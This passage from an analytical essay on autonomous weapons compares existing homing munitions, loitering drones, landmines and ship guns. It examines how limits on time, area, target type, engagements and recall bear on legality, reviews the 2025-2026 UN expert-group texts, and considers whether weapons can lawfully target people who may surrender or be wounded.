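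| HARM | Radar emissions | 4.5 minutes, over 90 km or more | A detected radar, or an area where one may appear |
| SMArt 155 | The heat and radar signature of a vehicle | Seconds; a similar shell, BONUS, covers a circle 200 m across | A patch of ground |
| Harpy | Radar emissions | 2.5 hours, over up to 500 km | A region and the types of radar |
| Shipboard gun | An object's speed and course | A few kilometers around the ship, for as long as the gun is on | When to switch it on, and where it may not fire |

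### The argument from precedent

The United States made the precedent argument in its 2018 paper. It pointed out that many states use Javelin missiles, which home in on targets that people have identified. Other common weapons, including the HARM and the SMArt 155, sense categories of targets and guide themselves to them. According to the paper, none of this hands a decision to a machine, even if the projectile "selects" its target. People set the parameters for when, where and how to use force, and sensors help the weapon carry out those people's intentions better. On this view, smart weapons have given states more control over force.

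This is largely right when fire-and-forget weapons are compared with the weapons they replaced. An ordinary shell explodes wherever it lands, while a SMArt submunition that finds no vehicle destroys itself. Anyone who objects to every weapon that selects its own target has to explain why a barrage of unguided shells would be better for the people living nearby.

The record of some defensive systems also supports the American case. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that nobody had reported civilian damage from the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, a land-based relative of the Phalanx, in 11 years. But its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian aircraft, and its commander can switch it off at any time. That record is therefore partly due to information received and judgment exercised after activation.

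The argument's main weakness is that it treats two kinds of weapon alike. The American paper covers both targets that an operator has identified and targets that someone has programmed into the weapon. A Javelin operator picks a particular tank, whereas with a SMArt 155 people pick only vehicles as a category, and the sensor determines which one is attacked.

The word "select" can obscure whether a person or the weapon chose the target. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020) notes that participants in the UN talks treat detecting a target as part of selecting it, and quotes an American description of a projectile that can "select and engage" the target its operator intends to hit. If a missile "selects" a tank the gunner has already chosen, nearly every guided weapon counts as a precedent. Heather Roff, a researcher who surveyed more than 230 missiles and bombs for the ICRC's meeting,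 suggested that "detection" better describes what current weapons do.

The Javelin is therefore poor evidence for letting a drone search a district for rocket launchers. The HARM, the SMArt 155 and the Harpy are much closer to that case.

### Chosen targets and chosen classes

The Pentagon's directive distinguishes between these cases. A homing munition counts as semi-autonomous if its crew maximizes the chance that only chosen targets are in the "acquisition basket", the region where the seeker can detect a target when it switches on.

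Whether a missile counts as autonomous depends on what the operator knows and does as well as on the missile itself. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the UN talks, the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. It is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank they have identified, but autonomous if they send it to loiter over an area and find tanks.

A crew that fires an anti-ship missile can quickly lose track of which ships are in the area the missile will search. A missile flying 100 kilometers at 300 meters a second takes about five and a half minutes, and in that time an enemy ship moving at 20 knots could reach any point in a circle of about 37 square kilometers. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle grows to about 1,500 square kilometers. The crew has still chosen one particular ship, but the missile may encounter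 several others first.

The directive sets no minimum probability. In a crowded strait, the best available tactics might still leave a ferry in the basket, and a lawyer could argue that the crew had maximized its chances all the same. (The crew would still have to obey the law of war, which might forbid the shot.)

A cleared area can still contain something unexpected. In December 1988, an American aircraft fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile with a dummy warhead during an exercise near Hawaii. The U.S. Navy had issued a warning to shipping, but the *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship, had left port before receiving it and strayed into the test range. The missile locked onto the *Jagvivek* instead of its intended target and killed a sailor. The planners had considered civilian ships and taken a sensible precaution, but it failed.

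Citing existing weapons as proof that the American categories are sound is also somewhat circular. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) acknowledges that officials wrote the definitions after considering weapons already in service. That was a reasonable way to write a policy, but it means familiar missiles fit the policy partly because officials had them in mind.

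The UN expert group drew a similar line in September 2026 when it excluded weapons restricted to a "specific group of targets" from its definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day that he understood the phrase to mean a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. On this reading, if they choose only a category or class and the system works out which objects within it to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

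An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), already said that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The chair had also proposed adding the word "specific", and a separate United Nations transcript records Nigeria's support for this. His example closely resembles the tank formation in the American directive.

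If the chair's reading is right, the definition of an autonomous weapon covers some of the weapons in the 2018 paper and not others. A Javelin locked onto a tank is outside the definition, and so, probably, is a HARM fired at a radar the pilot has detected. A SMArt 155 shell may be outside it if the gunners have identified a particular column of vehicles, but it seems autonomous if they fire into a wood where they only suspect there are vehicles. The Harpy, which the paper does not mention, is autonomous whenever it searches for any radar of a given type.

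But the chair's statement is not part of the adopted text, and the two definitions may differ in one respect. The American classification depends on how people use the weapon, while the chair said that the UN definition depends on what a system can do. A missile that can loiter and find tanks on its own might therefore be autonomous under the UN text even when a gunner fires it at a tank in plain view.

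Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon, but meeting that definition does not determine whether a weapon is lawful. The law prohibits weapons that people cannot direct at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that experts disagree about whether a class of targets can count as one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians limits when and where people may use autonomous weapons but does not justify a blanket ban on any existing or near-future type. That seems right for the Harpy, which a commander could lawfully send against radars on an empty coast. Whether judgment at launch is enough depends more on the particular search than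 on the type of weapon.

### When the search grows

The HARM and the Harpy are useful to compare because both find the same kind of target by the same kind of signal. The main difference is that the Harpy can search for about 33 times as long.

A pilot who fires a HARM at a transmitting radar knows where the radar is and that it is on. Most of what the pilot knew is probably still true four minutes later. Someone who launches a Harpy has to predict conditions over the next two and a half hours. In that time, the enemy might park a mobile radar beside a clinic, or friendly forces might move in with a radar the designers did not expect. The seeker would receive the same signal whatever stood next to the antenna.

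*Target profiles* (Moyes 2020) describes an "envelope" of time and space in which a weapon senses, analyzes and applies force without human engagement. The larger the envelope, the more the launch decision rests on prediction. One speaker at the ICRC's meeting likewise expected that giving a weapon more freedom in time and space would affect its predictability and reliability. Another question at the meeting was whether the weapon could attack several objectives in a row. This matters because a reusable drone could repeat an error for hours, whereas a Javelin missile destroys one tank at most.

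Some loitering weapons can already stay in the air long enough for long searches. The ICRC's report mentions the Hero 30, which can fly for 30 minutes and has a range of 40 kilometers, and the German-designed TARES, which can fly for four hours and has a range of 200 kilometers. In 2016, people chose the targets for both. A speaker cited in the report presented them as the sort of weapon that could become autonomous. An operator would then have to make at launch a judgment that people had previously made after the weapon arrived.

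The range of possible targets also matters, because a radar will probably still be military when a Harpy's flight ends, but a requisitioned bus may have returned to civilian use. Earlier drafts of the UN text would have restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, but the negotiators removed that limit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restoring it.

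The effects of area, time and target type depend on one another. A long search for warships in a closed sea zone may be safer than a ten-minute search for trucks in a market town, so no fixed time limit can separate acceptable searches from unacceptable ones. But the person launching the weapon needs to know enough about the whole search to judge it, which is harder when the area is larger, the search longer or the target profile broader.

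According to the ICRC's 2025 position paper, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A government that cites this practice as a precedent should accept these limits as part of it, because they are a large part of why people were willing to trust the weapons.

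The shipboard gun is also a doubtful example of judgment exercised only beforehand, because an operator supervises it and can stop it. But accidents can happen too fast for the operator to prevent. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. A captain facing real missiles can reasonably accept the risk of such accidents.

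### The landmine

Landmines show that a small search area is not enough to make advance judgment reliable. A soldier chooses the exact spot, the mine never leaves it, and it monitors an area hardly larger than a footprint. Yet the ICRC's position paper, which calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, observes that armies have used them with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable results for civilians.

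A mine fails on the other two counts. Its target profile is often just the pressure of a foot, which could be a soldier's or a farmer's. It may also keep working for decades. The soldier who laid it might have been right about who would use the path that week, but could not have known who would use it after the war.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is therefore a problem for the argument from precedent. Mines are older and more common than the HARM, and they too apply force on terms that people set beforehand. The 2018 American paper does not discuss them, and the U.S. Department of Defense leaves them out of its directive. Regulating mines separately may be sensible, but a history of weapons that strike without a new human decision should include mines and the fact that most states gave them up.

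Defenders can reply that the problem was the mine's crude trigger, not the timing of the judgment. The 1997 treaty partly supports this reply, because it does not ban mines designed to be set off only by vehicles. Some sea mines have been more selective still. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American mine no longer in service, sat on the seabed, detected submarines by sound, and launched a torpedo at one that matched its stored signatures. It posed little risk to civilians, since few travel by submarine.

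Even with a better trigger, the judgment made when the mine was laid could become outdated. According to the ICRC's meeting report, nobody could communicate with mines of this type once they were in place. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, but others stayed active for as long as their batteries lasted. If the two sides made peace while the mine was still active, a submarine that was a lawful target when the navy laid the mine would no longer be one, but it would sound the same.

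States have also shown that they can distinguish a tolerable weapon from a similar but dangerous one. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts a munition if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target. Each submunition must also be able to destroy itself and to deactivate itself electronically. The SMArt 155 meets these criteria. The exemption supports the American view that people can responsibly use some weapons that find their own targets, but it relies on fixed technical limits, which the United States has resisted for autonomous weapons in general.

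The ban on anti-personnel mines has recently lost some support. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, though the treaty does not provide for suspension or let a state complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict.

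These decisions weaken any claim that states have settled the question of mines for good, although most members of the treaty have stayed in it. They are much weaker evidence that a soldier's judgment when laying a mine protects civilians later. The five governments argued mainly from the threat of a Russian invasion, and a government can believe it needs mines while knowing they may kill its own citizens. A basic pressure mine laid near the Finnish border in 2027 could still explode under a hiker in 2047, unless it was designed to switch itself off or someone had removed it.

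## What limits must an authorization given in advance carry?

A soldier who lays a basic pressure mine decides where it can strike, but not when, how often or whom. Someone who activates a weapon that searches for its own targets, by contrast, can limit how long it searches, what area it covers, which targets it looks for and how many times it fires. They can also require that civilians be absent and make sure somebody can call the weapon back.

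### Two tests

The ICRC's 2025 position paper requires every possible strike to be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks a user can meet this test only if strict limits leave few enough outcomes to assess beforehand. A commander can probably think through everything a weapon might do during one hour against warships in an otherwise empty bay, but not everything it might do during a week in a city.

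A better sensor makes bad strikes rarer but still possible, so it is of limited help with a test that covers every strike. Leaving a village out of the search area rules out strikes on it, provided the weapon stays inside that area.

The U.S. Department of Defense instead relies on its rule that a weapon unable to finish an engagement within the commander's intended time and area must stop or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum for either, so the protection depends on the limits the commander chooses.

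In the American example, the parties agree to a cease-fire after a weapon's use has been authorized. A weapon with a one-hour limit will already have stopped if the cease-fire begins after three hours, but somebody has to recall it if the cease-fire begins after 20 minutes.

### What each limit controls

A time limit restricts how much the facts can change from what the commander knew. Keeping the weapon's search short leaves less time for soldiers to surrender or for an army to return a requisitioned truck to its owner. A time limit is also hard for an enemy to defeat, because a weapon can carry its own clock.

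A limit on area restricts what the weapon might encounter. A staff can study ten square kilometers of farmland closely, but probably not a thousand. However, the limit depends on accurate navigation. An enemy who sends false satellite-navigation signals might lead the weapon over a village while its software still calculates a position inside the boundary. Commanders therefore need to leave enough distance between the boundary and the nearest homes to allow for navigation errors, blast and fragments.

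Limiting the target type reduces the number of things the weapon could mistake for a target. For example, fewer civilian objects look like one model of air-defense radar than like military vehicles in general. Some proposals go further and would allow autonomous weapons to strike only inherently military objects.

A limit on the number of engagements stops a weapon from repeating an error. If a drone has mistaken a load of steel beams for a rocket launcher once, it may well do so again, and a limit of one strike gives someone a chance to look at what it hit. At the UN talks in September 2026, the ICRC rejected the claim that this limit is redundant, according to a UN transcript. That seems right, since a drone confined to one valley for one hour could still fire once or forty times.

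Limits on civilian presence reduce both mistaken strikes and harm to people near real targets. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, describes two ways to apply them. A force can use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or it can keep them out for the duration of the operation. The second is harder because the barrier or warning must keep working after launch. In 1988, a warning to shipping failed to protect the *Jagvivek*. A commander could also make the authorization lapse as soon as an observer reports a civilian vehicle entering the area.

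Recall is for events that nobody foresaw when setting the other limits. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists what an operator needs to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means such as a communication link. It adds that supervision is not a complete solution, partly because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can recall to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them, with a backup that deactivates them when they no longer serve their military purpose. The idea dates back at least to 1907, when a convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

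Armed forces have a serious objection to weapons that shut down when they lose contact, because an enemy could stop the whole attack by jamming the link. A force may reasonably prefer a weapon that carries on. But the force then can't call it off if there is a cease-fire or an unexpected convoy appears, so the other limits should be tighter. For example, the weapon might be allowed to continue for five minutes after losing contact rather than five hours.

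### A worked example

A simple model gives a sense of how much time and area matter. Suppose a drone is searching open country for rocket launchers, and civilian trucks appear there at an average rate of r per square kilometer per hour. The drone searches A square kilometers for T hours and mistakes each truck for a launcher with probability p. On average, rAT trucks appear, and the drone wrongly attacks rATp of them. If the trucks appear independently of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

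1 − exp(−rATp)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. "Wrongful" here means only that the drone hits something protected. Whether the commander broke the law is a separate question.

The inputs below are invented. Let r be 0.02, or one truck an hour in every 50 square kilometers, and let p be 0.05, so the drone misidentifies one truck in 20.

| Area searched | Chance of a wrongful strike in half an hour | Chance in six hours |
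|---|---|---|
| 100 square km | 5% | 45% |
| 400 square km | 18% | 91% |

The drone and its software are the same in all four cases. The drone encounters an average of one truck in the smallest search and 48 in the largest.

To bring the largest search back down to a 5% risk, engineers would have to improve the drone until it mistook only about one truck in 940 for a launcher, or the commander could cut the search to just under eight minutes. Better recognition might take years, if it is possible at all. A commander can shorten a search immediately, but the drone will then find fewer launchers.

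Without a limit on the number of strikes, the drone in the largest search has a 43% chance of wrongly attacking three or more trucks. A limit of two strikes rules that out, but the chance of at least one wrongful strike could still be close to 91% if there are few real launchers to use up those two strikes.

The model so far leaves out changes that invalidate the whole authorization, such as a cease-fire. If the chance of such a change is 1% in any given hour, it is about 0.5% over half an hour and 6% over six hours. This risk is small compared with the risk of mistaken identity in the largest search, but better sensors don't reduce it. Even a drone that never confused a truck with a launcher could attack launchers after a cease-fire had invalidated its authorization.

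These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Trucks appear at a steady average rate, spread evenly over the area, and none are there at the start.
- The drone sees the whole area all the time and examines each truck once.
- Its mistakes are independent of one another, and it attacks everything it mistakes for a launcher.
- Nobody is near the real launchers.

Some of these assumptions make the risk look too high, since one drone probably cannot watch 400 square kilometers at once. Others make it look too low. If ten civilian trucks were already in the area at the start of the smallest search, the chance of a wrongful strike would be about 43%, not 5%. A short time limit gives those trucks little protection, so someone has to check the area before activating the drone.

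The assumption of independence fails when vehicles travel together. Suppose the 48 trucks expected in the largest search arrive in convoys of 12, and the drone either recognizes a whole convoy or misidentifies every truck in it. The chance of any wrongful strike falls from 91% to about 18%, but one mistake may destroy 12 trucks. The simple formula therefore overstates the chance of a wrongful strike in this case and understates the damage a mistake can do. Fighting can also change the traffic. If people fleeing a bombardment raised the number of trucks tenfold, the risk in the smallest search would rise from 5% to 39%.

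An enemy can also deliberately make the model wrong. Fighters could fit rails to civilian trucks, both to draw the drone's fire and to turn the survivors against whoever launched it. If the drone then misidentified half the trucks it saw, the smallest search would again carry a 39% risk. Testers might have measured the original error rate accurately, but they did so before the enemy began altering trucks. The ICRC's 2019 paper distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). A test score mostly measures reliability, but a commander facing an inventive enemy also needs predictability.

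Because no combination of positive numbers brings the risk to zero, the ICRC's test, taken literally, would rule out any weapon that can make a mistake in a place where a civilian might appear. The reference to reasonably foreseeable changes probably allows for a truck that nobody could have expected. The ICRC also recommends using autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, which would bring r close to zero. Keeping r low is more dependable than relying on a low p, because an enemy can fool a sensor more easily than it can move ferries into an empty stretch of sea.

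### The limits in the Geneva texts

The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained most of these limits. It called on states to ensure that those responsible for using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, geographic scope and the number of engagements. Other measures would have confined weapons to a defined perimeter and restricted them to military objects.

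This draft was already fairly weak, because it said only that states "should" take these measures and set no maximum for any of them. It also called for weapons to be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a mechanism to shut themselves down. A state could therefore fit a timer and provide no means of recall, although a timer cannot respond to a cease-fire. An earlier version from November 2024 went further and prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

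The corresponding measures are in paragraph 36 of the report that the group adopted in September 2026. The day before adoption, the chair described them as essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, with added clarification, according to a United Nations transcript. The 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and geographic scope. The adopted report therefore kept the basic idea that people should limit a weapon's operation but dropped the restriction to inherently military objects.

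The version that delegations debated that week omitted the reference to the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The wording had also become more permissive. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC likewise read "can" as requiring only that users be able to do the things listed. On that reading, a state would have to provide a weapon whose search time a commander can limit, but the commander would not have to limit it.

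The chair revised the text again after that debate, so these comments are better evidence of the direction of the negotiations than of the final wording. But a similar change was adopted in another part of the report. The December draft called on states to ensure that a weapon's anticipated effects "are understood". Judging by the chair's later summary in a United Nations transcript, it is enough in the adopted version that they "can be understood".

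Human Rights Watch says that the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. Dropping predictability and reliability makes it harder to set sensible limits. A commander who does not know how often a drone mistakes trucks for launchers, or in what conditions, has little basis for deciding whether to authorize it for half an hour or six hours.

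Delegations also disagreed about how far the measures should be mandatory. The ICRC told the group that all of them are required, though their details will vary from case to case. Canada said they should depend on context and that it did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC has the better argument on time, area and target type. Every search ends when the fuel runs out, if not before, and a commander loses very little by choosing an earlier end.

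Recall is harder to require. Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because air defenses may face threats that arrive within seconds. That is a good reason not to require that a person be able to stop every shot. But a captain who has no time to stop a ship's gun from firing at one missile can still switch it off before the next attack, and a rule could require at least that ability.

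The ICRC acknowledged that the measures contain no fixed thresholds. States have agreed on numerical limits before. Under the 1996 protocol on landmines, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. But those rules cover a single kind of weapon, whereas a search for warships in a closed sea zone needs very different limits from a search for trucks near a market town. A treaty could reasonably leave the numbers open as long as it required each authorization to state them. Each government still decides what its commanders must specify, because the talks have only been extended for two more years, as reported in Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

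### Who sets the limits and who can extend them

People disagree about which stage of a weapon's life matters most for setting limits. Israel told the expert group that people might exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without continuous supervision. Britain warned that focusing too narrowly on one stage would miss important controls. Defina argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace the user's control when the weapon is used.

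These views are partly compatible on limits. An engineer can build in a maximum, for example by making a drone shut down after six hours whatever anyone orders. But the engineer cannot know whether even one hour is safe on a particular night, when a village near the search area may be holding a festival. Someone who knows the operation has to set the shorter limit.

The American directive roughly divides authority between senior officials, who approve a weapon for particular missions, environments and targets, and the commander, who chooses the time and area within that approval. Some weapons are exempt from senior review for certain uses, and the senior commanders who run American operations in each region must keep the weapons to those uses unless they get specific approval. So a captain could not use a ship's defensive gun against trucks ashore without approval from Washington, but could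 probably leave it on for six hours instead of one without asking anyone there, if the gun's testing and doctrine covered that length of use.

The directive is less clear about who may extend a limit during an operation. A weapon that cannot finish within its limits may continue after getting "additional operator input", but the directive does not specify the operator's rank or what they must know. Suppose a brigade commander allowed one hour because the staff had checked the road traffic for that hour. A lieutenant at the console who adds a second hour may know nothing about the traffic.

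A better rule would let only the person who set a limit, or someone senior to them, extend it, and only on the basis of fresh information. Stopping the weapon should be much easier, because a mistaken stop usually means that a target gets away, while a mistaken extension may kill someone. (Air defense is an exception, since a ship could be lost if someone wrongly switched off its gun.)

### Renewal

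A time limit achieves nothing if nobody checks anything before renewing the authorization. In the model, searching 100 square kilometers in twelve consecutive half-hour periods carries the same 45% risk as a single six-hour search.

Renewing an authorization helps if somebody checks for new facts each time, because it limits how long the weapon stays active after a cease-fire begins. If one begins at a random moment during a six-hour authorization, the weapon will stay active for another three hours on average, unless someone recalls it. With a proper check every half hour, the average is 15 minutes. The person checking might also notice a convoy on the road or a crowd leaving a town.

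Officers may stop checking after a while. By the twelfth request, eleven searches have apparently gone well, and refusing takes more explanation than agreeing. The officer has much the same reasons to approve quickly as the reviewers in Gaza who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target. Governments also find it easy to renew temporary powers. American presidents, for example, renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades.

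A rule against large changes can also miss a series of small extensions. The December 2025 draft would have stopped a weapon from "significantly" modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention. Ten extra minutes might not count as significant, but 36 such extensions would add six hours. The same problem arises when people grant the extensions, so a force needs to track the total time, area and number of strikes since the first authorization.

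An authorization should end unless someone renews it, and whoever renews it should record what they checked and when. The original authorization could also set a maximum total search time that the operator cannot raise. Once the search reaches that limit, a commander would have to justify it as if the weapon had not yet been launched. This would sometimes leave gaps in the search during which an enemy launcher could escape. But a force that has renewed the same search every day for a month is running a permanent patrol, and the officer who approved the first half hour never considered whether that was acceptable.

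## Can judgment be fixed in advance when the target is a person?

A commander can often decide on Monday that an enemy tank will be a lawful target on Thursday. Deciding this about an enemy soldier is harder, because by Thursday the soldier may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight. Limits on how long and where a weapon can operate reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a soldier can surrender seconds after someone activates the weapon.

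### A tank, a bridge and a bus

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. Nature means what the object is, and purpose means what the enemy intends to do with it.

A tank is military by nature, so planners can classify it years ahead, and engineers can program a sensor to recognize it fairly well because few civilian vehicles look like one. But a commander still has to choose where a weapon may search for tanks. In August 2022, Ukraine lined Kyiv's main street with wrecked and captured Russian vehicles, including tanks, and crowds came to see them. A weapon searching for those models might have found several among the sightseers.

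A bridge is normally civilian until the fighting gives it a military role. The ICRC's 2025 position paper gives the example of a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Planners can work out much about a particular bridge in advance, such as which roads it serves and when civilians use it, and then check shortly before the strike that the enemy still intends to cross. They could not write a general target profile for such bridges, because a bridge the enemy intends to cross looks the same as one it doesn't.

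Planners can settle even less about a bus that an army has requisitioned, because a sensor would detect the same shape whether the bus carried soldiers or civilians.

This is why the ICRC wants the UN text to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The restriction would favor armed groups that fight from converted civilian vehicles. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to its bed is arguably military only by use, so autonomous weapons could attack an army's tanks but not the group's pickups. However, soldiers could still attack a pickup they had identified themselves. They would lose only the option of sending a weapon to look for pickups, which seems reasonable given how many civilians drive them.

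### What a sensor would have to detect

Members of a regular army, apart from medics and chaplains, are lawful targets because they belong to it, whether they are attacking or asleep. In this respect they are like tanks. If nothing else mattered, planners could determine a soldier's status in advance, and a weapon would only have to recognize the uniform.

Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a person who is "recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight through surrender, wounds or sickness.

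Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so they can lose it and later regain it. The ICRC's position paper describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft counts as taking a direct part if the thief means to help the enemy but not if the thief acts for personal gain, although a camera would record the same theft in either case.

Many other cases also come down to two people who look alike to a sensor but have a different legal status:

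| What a camera might record | A lawful target | A protected person |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier bends down, holding a rifle | Getting ready to fire it | Laying it down to surrender |
| A soldier lies still | Waiting in ambush | Unconscious |
| A soldier waves both arms | Directing other troops | Gesturing in pain |
| A soldier moves toward the enemy's line | Attacking | Seeking medical care |
| A civilian carries weapons out of a base | Supplying the enemy | Stealing them to sell |

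Even the white flag, the best-known signal, is ambiguous. According to research that the ICRC cites, Belgium, Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to talk. At night, a thermal camera might show that someone is waving a cloth but not that the cloth is white.

Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic (2023) quotes an argument that recognizing surrender from body language requires understanding cultural nuances that biometric markers would not capture. But an AI model trained on enough footage might recognize raised hands more reliably than an exhausted soldier would.

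Better recognition would still leave two difficulties. First, some relevant facts do not appear in the image, such as a unit's recent offer by radio to surrender. Second, soldiers can fake surrender. In January 1991, Iraqi tanks reportedly approached the Saudi town of Khafji with their turrets turned backward, which the defenders took for surrender, and then opened fire. If engineers build a drone that spares anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers will soon learn to raise their hands until it leaves, so the drone would need some way to tell whether they are really surrendering.

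People can communicate with an enemy soldier to find out whether he wants to surrender. In May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, used gestures to plead with a Ukrainian drone overhead. The crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone if he wanted to surrender, and he walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines. The note gave him a way to prove that he meant to surrender, so the crew did not have to be certain what his first gesture meant.

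### The proposed ban

The ICRC wants stricter limits on autonomous weapons that target people than on those that target objects. Its proposed wording would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover weapons that use any other target profile representing a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

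This ban would still allow a weapon that searches for tanks, although tanks have people inside. The distinction is defensible because a crew that wants to surrender can usually climb out and move away from the target, which a soldier on foot can't do when the soldier is the target. But the distinction does little to protect a crew too badly hurt to leave the tank.

The ICRC thinks that using weapons that cannot recognize surrender or injury, especially in swarms, could break the rule against denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Suppose a commander launches drones at a trench held by 20 soldiers, all of them lawful targets. The first wave kills five and leaves another five too badly wounded to defend themselves. A second wave that attacks anyone who looks human would attack all 15 survivors, including the five wounded, who are no longer lawful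 targets.

The ICRC also worries about uses outside war. Police may generally use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that fires when it detects a person. Armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons too.

Ten delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons at the UN talks in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Some campaigners have wanted more than an anti-personnel ban. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued that only an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons would address all its concerns. Article 36 supported an anti-personnel ban in 2019 but stressed that it would not be sufficient.

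The draft that the UN expert group's chair circulated in July 2026 contained neither of the ICRC's proposals. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also didn't mention them when summarizing the elements adopted in September.

States could still add the ban, but any one of them can block it because the instrument requires consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the November conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" after Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

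### The case against a ban

Russia opposes new restrictions and argues that existing law already applies in full to these weapons. On this view, the only strikes a ban would newly prohibit are lawful ones.

The ICRC partly concedes this by describing its proposals as additional to existing law. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not say that every use would be unlawful. However, most states banned anti-personnel mines even though the law already restricted them, and a clear ban is easier to follow than a duty to predict, at launch, whether anyone in the area will try to surrender.

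Another objection is that some places contain only combatants. In parts of eastern Ukraine, nearly all the civilians left long ago, so a weapon there is much less likely to mistake a farmer for a soldier. This is a good answer to the concern about civilians, but it doesn't protect soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and there are more of them when fighting is heavy.

Defenders could then argue that gunners may lawfully shell a trench even if some of the soldiers in it are probably wounded already, so it seems odd to forbid a drone that might hit fewer of them. One difference is that gunners aim at the position, while the drone singles out one person at a time and may have a wounded soldier in full view of its camera when it attacks. A commander who chose a weapon that could not distinguish wounded soldiers from those still fighting would struggle to argue that nobody should have recognized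 the soldier as out of the fight. Still, if drones killed far fewer wounded soldiers than shells do, the ban would do real humanitarian harm.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than frightened soldiers because they don't have to protect themselves. A guard who sees a car speeding toward a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot. A machine could wait, even at the risk of being blown up, as long as no people were near it. This is a strong reason to replace the guard, but a remotely operated gun offers nearly the same advantage, since its operator isn't in danger either. The argument supports autonomy mainly where the radio link is too slow or the enemy can jam it. Even then, the machine has to be able to wait, which a small attack drone with five minutes of battery left can't do for long.

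The best candidate for advance judgment about people may be a weapon that only returns fire. Its target profile could be the muzzle flash of a gun fired at the soldiers it protects, rather than a human shape. Someone shooting at them is not surrendering or unconscious at that moment, and a civilian who joins an attack on them is taking a direct part in the fighting. This profile is based on conduct, which is most of what matters legally. The weapon could still mistake confused friendly troops for attackers, or kill a shooter who dropped the rifle a second after firing. The ICRC's wording would probably ban it along with much cruder weapons, and a narrower treaty might reasonably treat it separately.

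### Who last judged the person?

Existing rules and weapons differ in how close to the strike somebody last considers the individual.

The U.S. Department of Defense directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review only if they target equipment, so a weapon that selects people must normally pass both senior reviews. (The 2012 version had a similar exemption that excluded "selecting humans as targets".) The directive does not forbid such a weapon. If reviewers approved one, the last required human judgment could be the commander's when activating it, before knowing which people it would encounter.

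The exemption for defensive weapons also has a gap. A crewed speedboat is arguably equipment, so a ship's automatic gun that never went through senior review might kill the people on the boat. This could happen without anyone having considered those people in particular, though an operator watching the gun could still stop it.

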